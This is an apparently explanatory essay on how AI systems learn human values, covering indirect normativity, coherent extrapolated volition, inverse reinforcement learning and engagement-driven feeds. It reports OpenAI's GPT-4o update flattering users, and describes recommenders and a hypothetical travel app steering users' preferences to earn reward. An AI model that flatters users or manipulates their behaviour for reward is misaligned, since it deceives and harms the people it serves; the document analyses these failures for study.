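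Even a perfectly measured gap doesn't show which of the two answers is nearer to what the person values. Someone who keeps the money may have learned that they care less about a stranger's pain than they thought, or they may have given in to a temptation they regret the same evening. In the mouse experiment, the sight of live animals may have made people care about what mattered, or the countdown may have left them too little time to think about whether to use one animal to protect the others.

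For ordinary purchases, there is good reason to trust real choices over hypothetical ones, because a person who only imagines paying may forget what else the money could buy. For moral choices, there is often reason to trust the hypothetical answer more, because the person has no personal stake in an imagined outcome. Suppose Anna says she would return any money a company paid her by mistake, but she has kept two such payments. If an airline then refunds the same ticket twice, her assistant can predict fairly well that she would keep the extra refund, but it still has to decide whether to send the money back.

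## Asking what a person would want after reflection

Anna says she would return money that a company paid her by mistake, but she has twice kept such payments. Her assistant could try to resolve the conflict with one more question: "Should I follow the values you would hold after a thousand years of careful thought?" She can say yes in a second. If that reflection would leave her with one definite utility function, her answer refers to the whole function, including the values it assigns to refunds, ferries and situations nobody has imagined yet.

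Asking what a person would want after reflection offers the best reason to think that a simple question could be enough. Each standard gamble rules out some candidate functions, so identifying a complicated function takes many gambles. A question about reflection can pick out the function without describing it, just as "the oldest person in Norway" picks out one person without naming them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

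The counting bound still applies to this approach, because Anna's "yes" carries at most one bit of information. Her neighbour Ben might also say yes, even though a thousand years of thought would leave him with different values. The assistant can't tell from their identical answers how those values would differ, so it needs another source of information, such as a detailed model of each person's mind.

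### Specifying a function and computing it

A definition can be exact even if nobody can work out what it refers to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of indirect normativity, gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number has about 2^100 binary digits, so nobody could write it out.

Mathematicians can still estimate how many primes are in that range. The prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers there is prime, with a tiny relative error. An AI system might likewise estimate what Anna would conclude without simulating a thousand years of her thoughts, but nobody has proved a comparable theorem about what a person would conclude after reflection.

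Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to give an exact definition of this kind. It has three parts:

1. *A described person.* A mathematical model of one human brain determines what that person would think and do in any circumstances.
2. *An idealised setting.* The definition places the modelled person in an imagined environment with powerful computers and centuries in which to think about what is good.
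3. *An output.* The AI system's goal is to maximise whatever utility function the person finally settles on.

Together these parts define a function, whether or not anyone ever runs the calculation. The system can start with only the definition and reason about the likely output. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

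In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano argues that a system unsure of what someone would conclude can still act sensibly. Suppose the assistant manages Anna's estate and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that, after reflection, she would want the money to go to medical research and a 40 per cent chance that she would want it to protect forests. Giving it to the right cause is worth 1, giving it to the wrong one is worth 0, and holding it for another year is worth 0.9. The assistant waits, because waiting is worth more than the expected value of giving the money to research (0.6) or forests (0.4).

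If an assistant were wrongly 95 per cent sure that Anna would choose research, it would give the money away at once. Nobody could check its estimate, because the real Anna never does the thousand years of thinking. The weak results from Peng and colleagues' digital twins aren't encouraging. A complete model of a brain would contain far more information than their survey data, but nobody has one.

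Readers of Christiano's proposal worried that a powerful system pursuing such a goal might use up enormous resources to compute the output exactly, and destroy the things the goal was meant to protect. They also worried that the system might gain some control over the output. If the imagined person tries to predict what the system will do, the system's choices can influence the person's conclusions, perhaps steering them towards a utility function that is easy to maximise. A designer could keep any simulation of the system out of the imagined setting, but the person might later decide to build one there.

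### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already proposed an indirect goal based on humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI safety, starts with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his *volition*. To *extrapolate* people's volition is to work out what they would want if they:

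- knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
- thought faster, so that someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would see a simpler way;
- were "more the people we wished we were", so that Fred, who has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, would be horrified by the plan;
- "had grown up farther together", since people form their values partly through contact with one another.

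Yudkowsky lists three reasons to distrust an extrapolation of what a person would want. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when the person would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The proposed system acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes clearly agree, though a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The system needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecake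 that exists. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the system leaves the matter open, calls a programmer or shuts down safely.

Christiano's definition has no such rule for abstaining, but it describes the process of reflection more precisely. Yudkowsky calls the step between a person's brain and their volition "something complicated". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The two main problems, according to the wiki, are that the proposal would be extremely difficult to implement and that human values may not converge.

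### Learning only from lives the person would choose

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a more basic problem in a discussion of Shah's posts on value learning. Different experiences can turn someone into a different person with different values. A learner that tries to find someone's utility function by placing them in many virtual situations, with false memories of how they got there, might therefore not be measuring a single function. Shah agreed that if Dai is right, this is a problem for any approach in which an AI system maximises a person's expected utility.

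Wei Dai then suggested a way round it, in two stages:

1. The system learns from the present person only how they want their life to go while they work out their values. Anna might ask for a safe place to think, people to talk to and help with philosophical problems, with no other pressure from a powerful system.
2. The system predicts the lives that would meet those wishes, and learns the full utility function only from them.

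The first stage uses only questions that Anna may be able to answer now. Even if she doesn't know what she thinks about population ethics, she can know that she wouldn't want an advertiser or a year of loneliness to determine her view. Her answers also determine which experiences count, which partly answers the original objection.

Even the lives she would choose may lead to different values. Suppose two lives are equally likely. In one, she comes to value a future in the city at 1 and a future on a farm at 0, and in the other the values are reversed. Each future then has an average value of 0.5. But multiplying the values from the second life by ten wouldn't change any choice they represent, and it would raise the farm's average to 5 while leaving the city's at 0.5. Her choices within each life can't show which scale is right, so the system needs another rule for combining the two sets of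 values.

Shah replied that the proposal still uses a small part of a person's behaviour and a fixed rule for interpreting it. The behaviour is what the person now says about how they want their life to go, and what they do in the lives selected on that basis. The rule is that people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they say how they want their life to go. In terms of planners and rewards, this rule is a normative assumption. Shah thought it better than most such assumptions, but possibly wrong. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but some might be better off if they let an AI system argue with them about what they care about.

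Wei Dai accepted that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let a system argue with him safely. Shah answered that the learned function might still be close enough to the right one to produce a great future. That depends on where the remaining errors are, because one badly overvalued outcome can ruin the result, just as overvaluing the overnight journey ruined the assistant's bookings.

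### Whether reflection leads to one answer

There is a single utility function to find only if a person's values converge as they reflect. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the hypothesis that a given person's values would approach some utility function if they had suitable time and resources for reflection.

A small model shows how this could fail. Suppose Anna gives the interests of animals a weight between 0 and 1, and starts at 0.5. One argument always moves her halfway towards 1, and another always moves her halfway towards 0. If she hears the argument for animals first, she ends at 0.375, and if she hears it second, she ends at 0.625. If she keeps hearing them in turn, the weight ends up swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so her view after a thousand years depends on which argument she heard last.

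But suppose she becomes harder to persuade, so that the first argument moves her halfway to its conclusion, the next a third of the way, the next a quarter, and so on. She then approaches 0.5 whichever argument comes first. Whether more time for thought leads her to a stable view therefore depends on how she responds to arguments.

Real people also influence which arguments they will hear. Anna's mood when she first encounters an idea may affect whom she trusts, which may determine what she reads for years. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* worries that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, especially on how they compete for status. Some people may even want to protect their current views from further reflection.

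No experiment can follow a person for centuries, and short studies such as the kidney experiments can't easily separate clearer thinking from tiredness.

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* explores a way to get the benefits of long reflection without a long life. A person has a few days to answer a question and can consult a program, *J*, that also answers questions. *R*[*J*] stands for the answers the person gives with *J*'s help. If *J* = *R*[*J*], further reflection of this kind leaves the answers unchanged, and the person has reached a *reflective equilibrium*. Christiano notes that at least one such *J* always exists if its answers can be random.

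There may be more than one equilibrium, however. Suppose Anna asks *J* whether eating meat is wrong and always adopts its answer. Then a program that answers "yes" is an equilibrium, and so is one that answers "no". If she instead always gives the opposite answer, and *J* answers "yes" with probability *p*, she answers "yes" with probability 1 − *p*. The only equilibrium is then *p* = 1/2, a coin toss. The equilibrium doesn't show what she values in either case.

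*Humans Consulting HCH* describes a related process, in which a person answers questions with help from a machine that perfectly imitates how she would answer if she had the same kind of machine. Christiano called it the best model of a person's "enlightened judgment" that had been precisely specified so far, but also a pretty problematic one. No copy of Anna has to live for a thousand years, so each has less time to change into a different person. The final answer may still depend on how each copy divides up the question and which replies she trusts.

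Defenders of these proposals can give a good answer to some of this, because coherent extrapolated volition has the system act only where different paths of reflection agree, so the paths don't all have to end in the same place. If Anna's weight on animals stays between 1/3 and 2/3, the assistant can reject a purchase that harms animals and benefits nobody, since any positive weight counts against it. The assistant makes no decision about a purchase that she would favour at 0.4 and oppose at 0.6. Critics reply that careful reflection may lead people to such different values that little agreement remains.

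Some defenders add that reflection can lead to a good answer even if it doesn't lead to a unique one. If nearly every path of reflection leads to a future that people would be delighted with, choosing a path at random is far better than choosing a goal at random. The argument is plausible for ruling out outcomes such as human extinction, which few careful people would favour after reflection. It is weaker for strange ways of living, because someone who has spent centuries in an artificial setting might sincerely endorse a life that horrifies Anna now.

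### Choosing how to reflect

A designer has to decide what "careful thought" includes before a system can estimate its result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that such decisions hide value judgements in technical details. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, so the designer might leave it out of the model of Anna's brain. But she may care about hungry people partly because she can suffer hunger herself. The designer must also decide how long she thinks and whether to model other people.

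Yudkowsky answers that people's own wishes should determine how the system extrapolates them. This is reasonable up to a point, since most people already prefer some ways of changing their minds to others. Anna would rather change hers after reading good evidence than after three nights without sleep. But the system needs an initial procedure to learn which procedures she prefers, and different starting points may lead to different results, each of which she would endorse once she reached it, as with the two equilibria about meat.

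The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an ideal procedure could settle what a person should value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he examines the view that something is valuable for a person because they would have certain attitudes towards it under ideal conditions. He argues that a person's hypothetical selves have authority only if the person chooses to give it to them. If one careful version of Anna would return the airline's refund and another would keep it, she still has to decide which to listen to.

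Her "yes" to the assistant is therefore also a quick value judgement. The question is a one-step hypothetical, so her answer may depend on the wording. She might accept the conclusions she would reach among friends and good teachers but reject those she would reach alone in a monastery, even if both situations fit "a thousand years of careful thought".

More recent work proposes that AI systems should do the reflecting. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, and that this would be much better than locking in current values. People could observe this reflection, unlike a hypothetical thousand years of it. But a system's conclusions could depend on the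 order in which it encountered the arguments, and Anna might not accept them as her own.

The assistant can test a smaller version of the idea. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree with. If the airline will take the missing money out of a clerk's wages, the assistant could tell Anna so before dealing with the refund, and ask her again. If she now wants to return the money, the assistant has learned what she wants when she knows more. It can't check a prediction about a version of Anna that will never exist, because it can't ask her.

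## What behaviour in the wild reveals and what it hides

The assistant has three years of bookings that Anna made and paid for. When she chose a direct flight for 240 euros over one with a change for 180, she gave up 60 euros. Hypothetical bias can't have inflated that figure, because she actually paid it.

Behavioural data is also plentiful. Anna runs out of patience after twenty questions, but her bookings, clicks and calendar entries accumulate without extra effort from her. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, writing about the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, point out that Facebook's logs contain trillions of data points, and that videos, history books and literature also record what people do.

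People also act on preferences they couldn't put into words. Suppose Anna has chosen a seat on the left of the plane on 51 of her last 60 flights without noticing the pattern. A designer probably wouldn't ask about this, and if the assistant did ask, Anna might sincerely say she doesn't care. Her choices are good evidence that she does, or at least that something about those seats matters to her.

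### How actions become a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how a person's rewards lead to actions. The Boltzmann-rational model, which the assistant has already used for Anna's answers, also works for her behaviour. In a situation *s*, the probability that she takes action *a* is

P(*a* | *s*) = e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ e^(β*Q*(*s*, *b*))

where the sum runs over every action *b* open to her, and β is her reliability, as before. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Leaving home at five in the morning can therefore be her best action, however unpleasant, if it gets her to dinner with her daughter.

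The learner then works backwards from actions to rewards, revising its prior over reward functions after each action as it would after each answer.

Suppose Anna has chosen ten times between a direct flight and a cheaper flight with a change, and has taken the direct flight eight times. The assistant sets β at 1 and initially assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Under the first, the direct flight is worth 1 more to her than the other flight, even at its higher price. Under the second, it is worth 1 less. The formula gives a 73 per cent chance that she books the direct flight under the first function and 27 per cent under the second. Each direct booking therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first function by about 2.7, and each booking with a change divides them by the same number. After eight direct bookings and two with a change, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour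 of the first function.

If the assistant considers every possible difference in value instead of only two, the best fit is log(8/2), or about 1.4. If it had set β at 2, the best fit would have been 0.7, because the bookings determine only the product of β and the difference. This ambiguity does no harm if the same β applies to all Anna's choices, since doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. But if she books flights carefully and hotels carelessly, using a single β makes hotels seem less important to her than they are.

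For longer sequences of events, the learner has to work out how Anna would behave under each reward function it considers. This can take a lot of computation, so most methods use approximations.

The calculation also requires a list of situations and actions, which raw records of human life don't provide. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane. The learner has to recognise that a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot may be an important action. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the learner must also decide whether the blow is evidence of what he values. Labelling the blow as an ordinary action already treats it as evidence.

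A system could imitate people directly instead of using rewards, but this often doesn't help because software faces different tasks from people and can take different actions. Even for a similar task like driving, it would be hard to use a recording of someone driving in the 1930s to improve a self-driving car.

### What the record leaves out

Anna's bookings cover only the choices she was offered. Suppose every direct flight from her airport leaves before eight, every flight with a change leaves later, and she nearly always flies direct. She may dislike changing planes enough to get up early, or she may like early starts and not mind changing. Another three years of bookings from the same timetable wouldn't show which is true, but one question about a direct afternoon flight would. Her record also includes no trips during a strike or a family emergency, when a bad booking would do her the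 most harm.

A record of someone's behaviour doesn't include their beliefs. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A learner that ignores forgetfulness could infer that someone who keeps forgetting their password enjoys resetting it.

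False beliefs can mislead an observer about how much a person values something, as well as about what she wants. Suppose Anna pays 40 euros for cancellation insurance on every trip because she thinks the airline cancels one flight in ten. This makes sense if an uninsured cancellation would cost her at least 400 euros. But the airline actually cancels one flight in a hundred, and an assistant that assumes she knows this will infer that an uninsured cancellation would cost her at least 4,000 euros. It may then book her on needlessly roundabout routes to avoid the risk.

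An assistant can also misread a person's choices if it doesn't know which options she had. Suppose Anna's employer makes her use a booking site that doesn't list trains. The assistant finds fifty trips for which a train would have been cheaper and just as fast, and she flew every time. If she had been indifferent between the two, the chance of fifty flights in a row would have been about one in a thousand trillion, so the assistant becomes almost certain that she dislikes trains. If it knew that the site didn't list trains, it would learn nothing from these trips about whether she likes them.

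### Habit, temptation and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it lowers her utility by 1, and a learning algorithm tries to infer how much she values finishing it. She relaxes every day until the last possible one, when she does the work.

A person with a constant discount rate would do the task on the first day or never, because finishing earlier is slightly better. But many people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, a pattern known as *hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose Alice values something *n* days away at 1/(*n* + 1) of its full value. Doing the work is worth −1 to her, and the reward, which comes two days later, is worth 4. Working today is then worth 4/3 − 1 = 0.33 to her, while working tomorrow is worth 4/4 − 1/2 = 0.5. She waits, expecting to work tomorrow,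 and faces the same comparison the next day. On the last day she would lose the reward if she waited, so she works.

Steinhardt and Evans gave two learners the same observations of Alice, who finished a task on the ninth day. One learner assumed that she acted optimally apart from random errors. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished, it attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

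Researchers can add a bias to the model when they know what to add, but addiction is a harder case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health effects or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, so observing him in more of them wouldn't refute it. People who doubt the theory rely on what they know about addiction. They think a system that helps Bob shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments, even though he would probably take them.

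Long plans make it hard to infer values from behaviour because most of the evidence comes before the goal. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A learner that models them as enjoying boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that models the plan could get all 100 right, but a few small mistakes about the details would make it less accurate than the first. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first learner will still predict that the person carries on with the boring work.

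One objection is that real behaviour contains more clues. Someone studying for an exam reads different pages from someone reading for pleasure, so a learner that correctly infers the goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point to language modelling, where linguists describe sentences as trees. Models with these trees built in predicted the next word less well than models that simply used the preceding words. A correct account of the underlying mechanism may improve predictions only in rare cases.

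Developers may also have the wrong records for learning about plans, because they often have short snapshots of many people instead of long histories of individuals. If polls of different voters show a candidate gaining two points, they can't show whether 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or 6 per cent switched to her and 4 per cent switched away. Internet companies do hold long histories of individuals, but mostly of what they did online. Such a history may show a student reading course notes every evening but omit the exam and the internship that followed.

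### How small errors in the model become large ones

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate answer this question for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. They ask whether a learner with the wrong model would still find a reward function that ranks the truly best behaviour highest.

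A learner that assumes optimal behaviour isn't guaranteed to identify the best behaviour if the person makes any mistakes. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality is, even if the mistakes follow some other pattern, provided that in every situation the person takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. That condition covers ordinary carelessness, but not Alice, who relaxes on eight days out of nine, or Bob, if smoking is against his interests.

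If the best option is unavailable, however, the system has to rank the others. If it uses the Boltzmann-rational model, its ranking of all ways of behaving is guaranteed to be correct only if the model has no error other than a wrong value of β.

None of the standard models is robust to errors in the discount rate or in what actions are assumed to lead to. Anna's insurance is an example of the second error, because she and the assistant assign different chances to a cancellation. The discount rate can matter just as much. Suppose she gives up a holiday worth 1 to her this year to pay for something she will receive in thirty years. That reward must be worth at least 2.5 to her if each year's delay multiplies value by 0.97, and at least 8.8 if it multiplies value by 0.93. Researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out afterwards which rate a person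 was using.

These results set a strict standard, because a learned function fails if it gets even one best action wrong. Skalse and Abate note that a nearly correct discount rate would presumably lead to nearly correct behaviour, so in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they measure how far the learned function is from the true one. They can't just subtract one set of rewards from the other, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without affecting any decision, while reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference. Using measures that avoid this problem, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which options a person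 has, like the assistant's mistake about trains, are sometimes catastrophic.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies have already tried learning from behaviour on a very large scale. An *engagement-based* feed predicts which posts a user will reply to, share or linger over, and shows those first. It treats engagement as a revealed preference.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts selected by the engagement-based feed on Twitter, now called X, with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that the feed would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said, among other things, whether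 they wanted to see posts like each one.

The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds, measured in standard deviations (how much the answers usually vary).

| Participants' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wants to see posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
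| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts the algorithm selected, so their behaviour was some guide to their wishes. For political posts, though, their behaviour suggested the opposite of what they wanted. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so a company that looked only at time spent wouldn't have noticed the problem.

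These answers are better evidence than most hypothetical ones, because participants judged real posts from their own feeds. But the participants came from a website for paid online tasks, were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and judged posts one at a time. In interviews for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults thought about the balance of a whole feed, which neither a click nor a rating of a single post can show.

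Ranking posts by what people say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's posts by their stated wishes, the new ranking contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it removed posts by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The ranking had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with more civil posts available might get a better result.

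*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the conflict. The study surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the accounts people followed reflected their stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with them. The conflict was clearest for replies, which people often wrote to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to influence the algorithm disproportionately. The study is observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the conflict. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the system for predicting replies had been the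 largest source of posts that conflicted with users' values, and said that favouring friends' posts had since greatly reduced them.

In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the platform had the wrong model of what a reply means. Suppose Anna replies to one in twenty posts that she enjoys and one in five that make her angry. A system that treats every reply as a sign of enjoyment will infer that she prefers the posts that make her angry.

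The other source of conflict is within the person. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, analyses users with inconsistent preferences. Milli and colleagues summarise the paper as suggesting ways for a platform to find out whether it is serving users' quick impulses at the expense of what they value on reflection.

The length of a person's visits to an app doesn't show whether a change to the app helped them. Anna, for example, opens a news app meaning to read for fifteen minutes. If the app adds articles that she is glad to have read, she may stay for twenty-five. If it adds gossip that she can't resist, she may also stay for twenty-five, but wish afterwards that she had gone to bed. If it helps her find the news she wants more quickly, she may leave after ten minutes and be better off.

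Some behaviours may be better evidence of a person's values than others. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender that gives weight to whether people come back later, on the theory that returning is more deliberate than scrolling. Inferring values from return visits still depends on a model of the person, because people also return to habits they would like to break.

### Learning from reactions to a chatbot

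Companies that run chatbots collect similar evidence. They record whether users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two replies they choose, and whether they return. The conversations also contain clues, but these are hard to interpret. A user who rephrases a question may be dissatisfied with the answer or may want to go deeper, and one who stops writing may have what they need or may have given up.

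In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It later reported that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, by which time, according to the same document, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

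OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it had probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the ratings' contribution.

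A useful extra signal can change which reply training favours. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest reply scores higher. If user ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours flattery.

Before release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. Both the training and the user test relied partly on users' immediate reactions, so the test was poorly suited to showing that those reactions were misleading.

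A thumbs-up also comes too early to reflect the consequences of advice. If Anna asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job and it tells her she is brave, she may rate the reply highly that evening. Three months later she may wish it had asked about her savings, but the rating is already in the training data. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily and block a release over problems of this kind even when user tests looked good.

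### When the system changes the behaviour it learns from

A learner in the wild often decides what people see next, so it can affect its own future data even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Anna replies to 5 per cent of calm posts and 10 per cent of angry ones, and a feed starts by showing her equal numbers of each. After each round, it sets the new mix in proportion to the replies each type received. Angry posts make up two thirds of the second round, four fifths of the third and eight ninths of the fourth. Her reply rates haven't changed, but an observer who looked only at her activity would now think that she spends nearly all her time on angry posts because she wants to.

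People's choices can also change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Among those whose accounts the researchers could examine, 11.7 per cent of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed.

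Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following the accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, which helps explain the difference. The experiment detected no change in which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side, so it is evidence that the algorithm influenced particular opinions and habits, not that it changed people's values wholesale.

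Milli's and Epstein's teams both compared the algorithm's selections with posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow. An earlier version of the algorithm may have influenced those choices, in which case the comparison already includes some of its effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A system can influence people in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose a travel app earns a reward whenever a user accepts a suggestion. One version suggests trips that suit Anna's present tastes, and she accepts 70 per cent of them. Another shows her countdown timers and last-minute deals until she gets used to booking on impulse, and by the end of the year she accepts 90 per cent. If training counts acceptances over the whole year, it may favour the second version, and her later bookings will fit the theory that she loves last-minute deals.

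Anna's own assistant can cause a milder version of the problem. If it shows her only the three flights it ranks highest, she will book one of them, and the booking will seem to confirm the ranking. The assistant can reduce this risk by recording which options she saw and occasionally adding one at random, such as a train it expects her to reject. Her list would sometimes be slightly worse, but the assistant could discover that it was wrong about trains. But random options reveal only what she prefers now. To find out whether the assistant has changed her preferences, someone would have to compare her choices with the ones she made before she began using it, or with the choices of similar people who never used it.

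## Asking and observing compared and combined

Anna's assistant can use both her answers and her records. The table compares questions about imagined cases with records of ordinary life.

| | Hypothetical questions | Behaviour in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Information per item | At most one bit from a yes-or-no answer | More than one bit if she had many options, almost none if the action was predictable |
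| Control over situations | The assistant picks them | Only situations that happen to come up |
| Realism | Low, because nothing described will happen as a result | High, with real costs and real temptations |
| Effort for the person | A minute or two per question | None beyond living her life |
| Safety of gathering the data | Can cover a disaster without causing one | Evidence about disasters comes only from disasters |
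| Privacy | She decides what to disclose | Records disclose things she never meant to share, including about other people |
| Openness to strategic answers | High when exaggerating pays | Lower, because pretending costs something |
| Dependence on a model of human error | Needs a model of how she answers | Needs a model of how she acts, plus her beliefs and her options |

When Anna books one of the forty flights on her screen, she ranks it above the other 39, so the assistant can learn up to 5.3 bits (log₂ 40) from her choice. But if she takes the same flight every Monday, the assistant learns almost nothing new from the fiftieth booking.

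The number of questions is a poor measure of effort, because some questions take longer to answer than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore compares methods by the minutes people spent. Choosing between two clips took longer than giving a simple label, but after 20 minutes the methods based on choices had trained considerably better agents. Choices alone had no obvious effect on how safely the agents behaved.

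Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that observing people is more realistic than asking them to compare options, because people may find it hard to judge such comparisons in the abstract. They also warn that malicious actors could use a better understanding of people to manipulate them or invade their privacy.

Anna has little reason to deceive an assistant that works only for her. But suppose her team shares an assistant that asks everyone how much they dislike each possible meeting time and picks the time with the lowest total. Anna's true dislike is 3 for nine o'clock and 0 for ten, while her colleague Ben's is 0 for nine and 5 for ten. The assistant should pick nine, but if Anna says 8 instead of 3, it picks ten. To mislead an assistant that learned only from behaviour, she would have to turn down real meetings.

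### Answers, corrections and actions as choices

To combine a person's answers with their observed behavior, the assistant needs a common way to interpret them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating everything a person does as a choice from a set of options. The assistant has to specify what the options were and what course of events each one stands for.

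| What Anna does | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a comparison | The two trips described | The trip itself |
| Books a trip | Every trip she could have booked | The trip itself |
| Moves a flight the assistant booked | Every change she could have made | The trip with that change carried through |
| Switches the assistant off halfway | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The plan stopping there, or continuing |

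The probability that she picks option *c* is then

P(*c* | *r*) = e^(β*r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ e^(β*r*(ψ(*c*′)))

where *r* is her reward function, ψ turns an option into the course of events it stands for, and the sum runs over every option *c*′ in the set. If an option could lead to several courses of events, the learner uses their average reward. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, applied to more kinds of behaviour.

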